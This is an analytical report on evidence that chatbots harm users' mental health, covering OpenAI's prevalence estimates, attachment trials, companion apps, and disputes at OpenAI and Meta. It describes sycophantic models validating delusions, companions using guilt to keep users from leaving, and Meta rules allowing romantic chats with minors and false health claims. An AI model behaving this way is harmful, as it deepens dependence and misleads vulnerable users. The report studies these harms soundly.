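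When a condition is this rare, modest errors can change the estimate a great deal. If the detector missed half of the people with signs of psychosis or mania and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 0.14 per cent, or 1.1 million people. If it also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, the share would be 0.04 per cent, or 320,000 people. These error rates are hypothetical, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.

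Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said people prone to delusional thinking, who make up 5 to 15 per cent of the population according to some studies, may be especially vulnerable to constant validation. If ChatGPT's users resemble the population, that would be 40 to 120 million people. This estimate includes anyone who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted only people whose conversations already showed signs of an emergency, so both figures could be right. The professionals' objection is strongest against Sam Altman's statement that serious problems can arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", which might suggest that only a few people are at risk.

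The definition of attachment matters just as much. In a survey of 1,000 chatbot users cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, 76 per cent had questionnaire scores indicating light to moderate dependence, about 500 times OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment. The questionnaire counted mild, self-reported dependence, whereas OpenAI searched conversations for emotional reliance, which it defines more narrowly.

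OpenAI's estimates also date from after GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, so they don't measure how many people were in distress that spring, when the more flattering versions were in use. They don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, either. Someone in a manic episode who opens ChatGPT to plan a trip might be counted, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the episode.

### Reported crises

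The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

These cases are evidence that something can go badly wrong, but not of how often it does. Reporters find people whose families speak up, whose conversations survive or whose stories are striking. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some of them will become psychotic in any given week even if the chatbot plays no part.

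The conversations make coincidence a less convincing explanation, because a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can assure someone for weeks that a false discovery is real. If a person's belief grew as ChatGPT elaborated on it, the transcript is evidence that the chatbot contributed, even if the person was already vulnerable. The transcript is weaker evidence that the person would not have become ill without the chatbot.

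A 2026 review by Chung and colleagues, summarised in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, collected 36 cases from the media, which may include some of the same people. Typically, the person had used a chatbot every day, often for hours, or had become emotionally dependent on it. But some deteriorated within 48 hours, so prolonged use does not seem necessary. Severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents, although newspapers may be more likely to report a case if the victim is young.

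### Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether a chatbot's design causes attachment. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, changed the behaviour of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding more of it made the model joke, express feelings, talk about itself and show an interest in the user as a friend might, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers made five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (most friend-like).

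They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions for four weeks of five- to ten-minute conversations every weekday. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or political policy, with a model that did or did not remember earlier chats. About 89 per cent completed the study, far more than in the OpenAI and MIT trial. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the model once and answered questions a month later.

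The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model with people who used a relationship-avoiding one. Every outcome except the two health scores is on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Difference with a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (unclear) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
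| Reliance on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations (unclear) |
| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | +0.04 standard deviations (unclear) |

"Unclear" again means that the difference could easily be chance. People became more attached to the friendlier models without finding them more helpful or becoming measurably healthier. The interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely in either direction. A few people could still have been harmed without changing the average much. If the friendlier models had worsened the emotional health of one user in a hundred by one standard deviation, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations.

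People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as the novelty wore off. A company that compared the models after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would later like the relationship-seeking ones. Over the month of sessions, people who used these models also became sadder about the conversations ending.

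Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants grew sadder about parting from the model while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency formation. Roughly 25 per cent of people given a relationship-seeking model showed this pattern, compared with roughly 21 per cent of those given a relationship-avoiding one, or about one more person in every 23. Most of those who showed it would therefore probably have done so with a relationship-avoiding model too. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the increase was one more person in every 11.

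"Dependency" is a strong word for a classification based on trends in a few ratings, with no clinical diagnosis. The study also tested only for an increase, and a test for change in either direction would have been borderline significant. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the model. Still, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once.

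Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate friendliness setting of +0.5, and people liked the most intense version less. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 commercial and open models and placed the typical 2025 release at +0.28. Newer models tended to be friendlier. If these results carry over to larger models, companies that make their chatbots slightly friendlier may be moving them towards the setting at which people become most attached.

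People who discussed their feelings with the model for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once, their emotional health was no worse, and the people who discussed politics seemed to have improved. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take time away from something more useful without doing direct harm.

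None of this tests heavy use. Participants spent less than an hour a week with the model, while the people in the reported crises often spent hours a day.

### Companion chatbots and the users who stay

People choose to use companion chatbots, which are designed or used as friends or partners, and often spend much longer with them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and invited them to a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The year-long interval is an advantage over four-week trials, but only 439 people (37 per cent) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, a method that works only if they modelled correctly why people dropped out. Users who had recovered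 and lost interest might have ignored the invitation, as might those who were doing worst.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games daily for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and people assigned a companion may respond differently from people who seek one out.

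*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people stop using AI and compared them with a control group. Loneliness fell and social interaction rose among those who stopped. This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary use can displace human company, although participants knew they had stopped using AI and may have expected to feel better.

The benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day. If heavy daily use were the main cause of loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The benefit was greater for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. The study's explanation is that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, but people who opened an account early may also differ from later users in other ways.

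How long people spend with a chatbot also depends partly on how it behaves. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a language model pose as a user, exchange a few messages with a companion and then say goodbye, for instance with "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, including Character.AI, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as though nobody had said goodbye. Because no real users took part, the conversations show how the apps behave but not how users are affected. Still, they make it harder to assume that long sessions reflect only what users wanted. Meta AI's heart-trained model, by contrast, tended to say goodbye too soon, so a company can evidently lengthen or shorten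 conversations.

### Adolescents

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and 28 per cent used one daily. There is much less evidence on how chatbot use affects teenagers than on how it affects adults. Kirk and colleagues studied only adults, so their finding of no average harm may not apply to teenagers.

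*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports the clearest result on who becomes dependent. Among Chinese adolescents followed over time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. This directly supports reverse causation, though a single study from one country cannot rule out that dependence also harms mental health.

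Why people use a chatbot also seems to matter more than use itself. In a study of young adults described in the same review, those who used generative AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less of both and were less lonely. But people choose how they use chatbots, and depression may lead some to seek comfort from them.

Even if anxiety leads to heavy chatbot use rather than the reverse, a company's choices could still do harm. If anxious teenagers are the most likely to become dependent, a chatbot tuned to encourage attachment will affect them most. It remains unclear whether the dependence itself harms them, for example through lost friendships, lost sleep or not seeking treatment they would otherwise have sought.

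### Relief of loneliness and OpenAI's position

Some people feel better after talking to a chatbot. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that a small proportion of companion users have said the chatbot prevented a suicide attempt, but cautions that feeling helped does not establish that a chatbot is clinically safe. Although these users know their own lives better than a researcher does, they cannot know what would have happened without the chatbot.

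The relief is compatible with the results of the month-long trials. In Kirk and colleagues' study, a conversation with a relationship-seeking model improved people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than a conversation with a colder model did. This advantage shrank over the month and left no measurable gain in health. A chatbot can therefore comfort someone each evening without making them less lonely in the long run. The comfort still matters, especially to someone who has nobody else to talk to that night.

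*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds stronger evidence of benefit for chatbots that deliver a structured course of therapy, which can reduce symptoms in the short term, than for open-ended companions. It describes dependence and the displacement of other relationships as documented in some groups of users, but not yet measured across the whole population.

OpenAI takes a similar view of causation, pointing out that mental illness and distress exist in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably encounter them. In 2023, 20 per cent of American high-school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they had considered attempting suicide, so it would be surprising if no suicidal conversations reached ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues likewise say that how long people use a model and how they felt beforehand complicate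 the causal relationship between its behaviour and their wellbeing.

This is a fair reading of the population figures, but OpenAI has acknowledged more than that about individual cases. After the parents of a teenager who had died sued the company in August 2025, it said its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Heavy use could therefore cause harm in a specific way, because only people who talk for a long time reach the point where the safeguards weaken. It remains unclear how often this happens and how much a particular tuning choice adds to it.

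### Linking harm to a tuning change

To show that a tuning change caused harm, a study would need an A/B test of two versions that differed only in that change. Comparing HH with its predecessor would test the whole April 2025 update, so testing the thumbs-up signal alone would require a version of HH trained without that signal.

The analysis would then have to compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including people who stopped using the chatbot. Comparing only the heavy users in each group would bring back the problem that people choose how much to use the chatbot. A change that increases use might be harmless, and a change could do harm without increasing use, for example if it led the model to confirm a delusion in a short conversation.

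The study would also have to last long enough for effects to appear, and measure users' lives outside the app. Kirk and colleagues found that a single conversation had no clear effect on people's wish for companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations did have an effect. Researchers could survey both groups before the change and again several months later about loneliness, time with other people, sleep and symptoms. For young people at risk of suicide, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends measuring frequently and recording whether they receive treatment, because a chatbot might delay them from seeking professional help.

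Detecting a change in the rate of rare crises requires far more people than any academic trial has recruited. Suppose a change to a chatbot increased the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a quarter, from 0.07 to 0.0875 per cent. A study would need about 400,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase. The two groups together would be one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users.

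An automatic detector could count the cases, and its errors would matter less than they do for a prevalence estimate. If it wrongly flags the same number of healthy people in both groups, these errors cancel out when researchers subtract one count from the other. They would not cancel out if the new version changed how people write, for instance by inviting them to talk about their feelings. Clinicians would therefore need to check a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from each group without knowing which version produced them.

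Consent is a harder problem. Phang and colleagues believe that users should be told about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to join. But the people most at risk might decline, so a study of volunteers could miss the harm. A company already running an A/B test could also count crises without exposing anyone to another version, but it would have to analyse very private conversations.

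OpenAI may already have the data for one such comparison. In April 2025 it gave HH to some users and not to others, and it has since built a detector for signs of psychosis, suicidal intent and attachment. If it kept the conversations, it could run the detector on those from both groups. The test was probably too short to reveal slow changes in people's lives, but the comparison might show whether HH was causing distress in more people before the company released it to everyone.

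## OpenAI's disputes over companionship, warmth and erotica

OpenAI employees were arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. Since then the company has repeatedly had to decide how far its products should act as a friend or lover, with no study from which it could estimate the harm. Reports of harm have influenced these decisions, but so have complaints from users attached to the chatbots and competition from Google.

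### Replika and the 2021 ban on adult content

In 2020 OpenAI sold outside developers access to its language model through an API, which let their software send text to the model and receive its answers. One customer was Replika, an app for creating a chatbot friend. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely.

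Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, saw troubling signs of dependence when Replika started charging for erotic messages. He recalled distraught users writing on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. In Gretchen Krueger's tests, the model sometimes gave detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide, which raised the concern that someone who relied on a companion during a crisis might get dangerous advice from it.

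Staff debated the matter in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika use OpenAI's technology, while others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. That is a good reply to people who simply disapprove of chatbot romance, but a weaker one to Krueger, who told the Times that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back" carried risks. People are less free to leave if the company has designed the product to make leaving hard, and an adult who chooses a romance with a chatbot has not agreed to receive bad advice about suicide.

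OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, though it is unclear which of them ended the arrangement. In 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". The rule covered erotica but did not address friendship with chatbots, which can foster dependence without sexual content.

Krueger said in 2025 that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She and Adler spoke on the record, and Rodichev, who worked for the other company, supports their description of Replika's users. But they were recalling events from five years earlier, and nobody has published the memos. The employees who defended adult choice are anonymous, and only the outline of their argument is known. The recollections show that staff had identified dependence as a danger, but not that anyone had foreseen what would happen when OpenAI trained a model on its own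 users' preferences.

### A more personal ChatGPT

In 2023, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the Bing chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, and OpenAI staff discussed how such a model might manipulate people. Meanwhile, ChatGPT was becoming more personal. According to The Decoder, Altman repeatedly cited *Her*, a film about a man's romance with an operating system, as a guiding vision for it. When OpenAI demonstrated advanced voice mode on a livestream in May 2024, the voice grew so flirtatious that the company cut the sound.

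The research on emotional use that followed led to a modest proposal to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed until OpenAI learned, months later, how severely some users had been affected.

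The sceptics were right that the study could not show that long use caused the worse outcomes. But a break reminder is easy to add and a user can ignore it, so OpenAI didn't need strong evidence to try one. On this account, no executive rejected the proposal, and the researchers may never have pressed it hard enough to force a decision. The April 2025 launch was different, because the company heard its testers' objection and went ahead anyway.

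After that launch, OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy and devoted more resources to the problem, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Low reposted. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave the company a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. He said colleagues approached him afterwards to offer help, some with stories about their own friends and relatives.

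### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025 and described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. It removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT at the same time, without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes two kinds of complaint. Some users had built their work around a particular model and had their routines broken, while others felt they had lost someone. In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, one Reddit user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression and praised a warmth that "felt... human". Three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would come back, but OpenAI restored it only for paying subscribers.

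The following week Altman, Nick Turley and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, discussed the episode with reporters over dinner. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with a better model and had not considered how attached some users were to the old ones. Altman said that only "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships with a model, one-sided attachments like those some people form to celebrities. He had felt no grief over GPT-4o himself.

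This is the best-sourced decision in the dispute, because the chief executive explained it on the record within days. His explanation makes it unlikely that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to protect people. The Decoder notes that the removal followed public reports of psychotic episodes among users, but OpenAI would hardly have reversed itself in three days if safety had been the main reason. Limiting GPT-4o to subscribers reduced the number of people exposed to it but did not screen out vulnerable people, and those willing to pay to keep the model probably included many of the most attached.

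### Code orange and code red

By October OpenAI was treating GPT-5's cooler reception as a commercial problem. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had gone viral, and the Gemini app had briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Turley declared another "code orange", this time over competition. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users and linked to the memo with the target of 5 per cent more daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of his message from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. The Journal separately reported an October code orange aimed at growth, so this alert is better documented than the spring one over sycophancy, for which the Journal is the only source. Neither account identifies who chose the 5 per cent figure.

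A company can pursue a growth target without making its chatbot flatter users. Fidji Simo, for example, wanted to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable, and to help people discover its existing features. But Turley had complained partly about how the safer model came across, which gave staff a reason to make it warmer. That month, Altman also announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax ChatGPT's manner, and users could soon choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". He was more cautious in a public question-and-answer session the same month, saying he doubted that this was the last time OpenAI would face such challenges with a model.

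In November, news broke that Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, was leaving OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI is having a mental health crisis* reported her departure alongside months of growing complaints about users' mental health. The timing is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that she left over a disagreement.

On 1 December Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that his memo called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. The Journal reported that side projects such as the Sora video generator were to stop for eight weeks. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, and Altman told staff that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". He wanted to achieve this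 through "better use of user signals", the same kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He also asked for more personalisation, which draws on ChatGPT's memory of the user. Some doctors and victims' advocates have suggested that this feature worsened some users' mental-health problems.

According to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now enjoy the benefits. He may have been right, since the company had adjusted the weight it gave these signals. But LM Arena's voters tend to reward agreement, so a team told to reach the top of that leaderboard needs separate tests to check whether it got there by flattering people.

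The memo came out of a longer argument about resources. Simo and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had pushed OpenAI to invest more in ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the matter. Researchers prioritized more capable models, including "reasoning" models, which work through hard problems slowly and help less with tasks like drafting an email. In December executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, so they could improve it. The Journal doesn't report that these employees raised a safety concern, so it isn't clear that this repeated what happened in April.

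An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the two philosophies conflict and said the company plans to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence through wide adoption of AI tools. The aims may well be compatible in the long run, since ChatGPT's income helps to pay for research, but in the short run the memo required staff to put one ahead of the other. Her answer also does not address the dispute about users' wellbeing, because a company could fund both its researchers and its chatbot generously and still train the chatbot to please people too much.

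### Advertising and Zoë Hitzig's resignation

The delay to advertising was short, and Simo announced an advertising test in January 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned over it. Her signed essay is the main public evidence of disagreement inside OpenAI about the plan, but it cannot show what other staff argued or who made the final decision.

Advertising cannot explain why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, because the company restored the model five months before it announced its advertising test. Most users who campaigned for GPT-4o were also on tiers that would carry no advertisements. The new incentive applies to people on the free and Go tiers, so if advertising eventually affects ChatGPT's manner, it is more likely to do so through the default model those people use.

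### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other models. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had earlier brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a newer model, and because they liked its warmth. The company said it had used their feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It gave low use as the reason for retiring GPT-4o. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's figure that "only 0.1% of users" still chose the model each day.

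The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand for GPT-4o because free users could no longer select it. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of users had access, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. The number of people is also uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The same percentage of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000.

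The Journal, as summarised by The Decoder, reported a second reason. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. Both could be true, since a company has little reason to keep a risky product that few people use. The second comes from unnamed sources, but it fits Altman's public acknowledgement in October that some users loved the model and that it was harming others.

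OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to some customers. Developers could still use it through the API, and some users attached to the model were building their own versions that way. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could keep it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose. These exceptions make sense if the danger lay mainly in long personal conversations on the consumer app. They also let the most determined users keep using the model outside ChatGPT's built-in safeguards.

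Some of the users who wanted to keep GPT-4o said it had saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April, and called getting rid of it "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her chatbot persona, Jayce, had helped her feel affirmed and understood. Another user had told Altman on Reddit that the strong bonds people formed with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success". More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep the model. A Syracuse University researcher who analysed posts from the campaign found clear emotional attachment in only about 27 per cent of them.

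Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. This is a reason to offer a warm chatbot, but not necessarily GPT-4o. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 had settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Many users found these inadequate, partly because the newer models discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI had decided that its model should not encourage such relationships, and a friendlier tone could not restore them.

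The users had a stronger complaint about how OpenAI withdrew the model. After the August revolt, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), and in October he promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. Individual subscribers then got 15 days' notice, while organisations with custom GPTs got 64. Johnson compared the loss to losing a friend or other close connection, and Lampret feared that it could lead to suicides. One woman in Seinfeld's *The Women Who Lost Their AI Boyfriends* (2026) said it was "like having lost my husband". Even if OpenAI was right to retire the model, this grief was foreseeable, and a longer transition with some support might have reduced it.

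People harmed by a chatbot are less able to campaign. An Observer investigation hosted by the Pulitzer Center describes a man called Jim, who suspected that a chatbot was making him ill but could not make his family or doctors understand. In April 2025 he damaged a neighbour's property to force a medical assessment and was taken to a psychiatric facility. His doctors now believe that extended chatbot use led to a psychotic episode, but they took months to make the connection. A company that relies on the number of complaints will therefore hear more from people who miss a model than from people like Jim. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, but neither its list nor the petitions can show whether the model helped more people than it harmed.

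### The plan for an adult mode

Altman's October 2025 announcement also reopened the question of erotica, which OpenAI had closed in 2021. He wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". He defended the plan by saying OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". According to a Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he gave his employees no warning and suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue. The planned feature was limited to text. A spokesperson described it as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

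Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members advise the company and pose questions. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* that none of the council's eight members was a specialist in suicide prevention. After Altman had announced the product, OpenAI said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

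By the time OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, it had already told the members that it planned to go ahead. The members objected unanimously but had no power to stop the launch. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find ways around the age check. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder writes both that the council "voted" and that it "pushed back", so it is unclear whether there was a formal vote.

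Other people raised objections of their own:

- Employees warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and the displacement of real social and romantic relationships.
- Engineers found the feature hard to build, because they had trained the models to avoid sexual content. When they used training data that included such content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.
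- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times.

The last two points come from a Financial Times report retold in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The investors' view contradicts Altman's reported expectation of growth, and no published figures show which was right.

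OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software, which the Journal reported had at times mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. At that rate, about 12 million of OpenAI's roughly 100 million weekly under-age users would pass as adults. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10 per cent for all users. The two figures are compatible. If 80 million of 800 million weekly users were misclassified, and 12 million of those were minors, the other 68 million would be adults mistaken for minors.

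OpenAI could admit fewer minors by treating every doubtful case as a child, but it would then block more adults or have to ask them for identification. Suppose a stricter setting admitted only 2 per cent of minors but misclassified 15 per cent of the 700 million adults as minors. It would admit 2 million minors instead of 12 million and wrongly block 105 million adults instead of 68 million. A company hoping to grow has a reason to avoid that setting.

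Even a perfect age check would address only half of the council's objection, because adults can become dependent too. The council was worried about attachment rather than explicit language. Supporters of adult mode can point out that adults are free to read erotic novels, but a novel doesn't reply to its reader or remember what they said the night before. The dispute therefore raises the same issue as the one over Replika, except that OpenAI was now designing the companion itself and had its own targets for daily use.

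OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president in charge of product policy, in early January after a leave of absence. She had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to Futurism. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* notes that the Journal, which broke the story, relied partly on anonymous sources. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI punished her for dissent, and without the complaint and the company's investigation of it, outsiders have no good way to tell which version is true.

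OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, delayed it to the first quarter of 2026, and in March postponed it indefinitely. Press accounts differ on how final the postponement was. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* describes the plans as abandoned, but Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing them as "on hold" and says that staff had debated scrapping the feature. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

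It is unclear whose objection mattered most. The council had objected two months before the postponement, but by the time of the postponement engineers still had no reliable way to filter the output or keep minors out, and investors had begun to question the plan. The Next Web's interpretation is that the investors may have been decisive. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding on the product.

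## Meta's rules for chatbots that talk with minors

In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described the contents of a Meta rulebook that set out what its chatbots could say to children. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. Staff and contractors used it to decide which outputs to accept when they built and trained the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

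### What the standards allowed

The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but banned it from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The standards also included sample lines for romantic role-play with a minor and let chatbots compliment young children on their bodies.

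The standards relied heavily on examples of acceptable and unacceptable outputs. The table draws on these two accounts and two others: Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a copy of the Reuters report, and a companion article, Horwitz's *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025).

| Subject | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Romance with a minor | Romantic or sensual conversation | Describing sexual actions in role-play |
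| A child's appearance | Calling the child attractive | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Health | A false claim that crystals are a usual treatment for advanced colon cancer | Definitive advice, in words such as "I recommend" |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech |
| Images of children fighting | A boy punching a girl in the face | One girl impaling another |

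Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. He also said that chatbots should never have been allowed to have such conversations, and admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children only after Reuters asked about them that month. It did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, including the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to release the revised document.

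The claim that the permission was an error is hard to accept in full, because it looks like somebody's deliberate decision. It appeared both as a general rule and in sample dialogue. Its writers had also thought about where to stop, since they separated romance from descriptions of sex and added a limit for children under 13. Others may still have approved the 200 pages without noticing this example, and the standards did not claim to describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

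In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2025), ten senators asked which people or teams had to sign off on the policies for users under 18. Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked how staff added examples to the document. He also pointed out that the rules included examples of conversations with children under 13, whom Meta does not allow on its platforms. Meta needed some rule for younger children who lie about their age, but it could have told its chatbots to end the conversation.

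### From a written rule to a chatbot's answers

Companies can use rules like these during training to filter data and set rewards. To filter data, annotators compare a chatbot's answers with the examples in the rulebook and label them acceptable or unacceptable, and engineers remove the unacceptable ones from the training data. With enough labels, engineers can also train a classifier to check new answers automatically, including those in live conversations. To set rewards, companies can lower the score of answers that resemble those annotators rejected. Meta used a safety score based on annotators' judgements in its published experiments on Meta AI, but it has not described how the leaked standards fed into that score.

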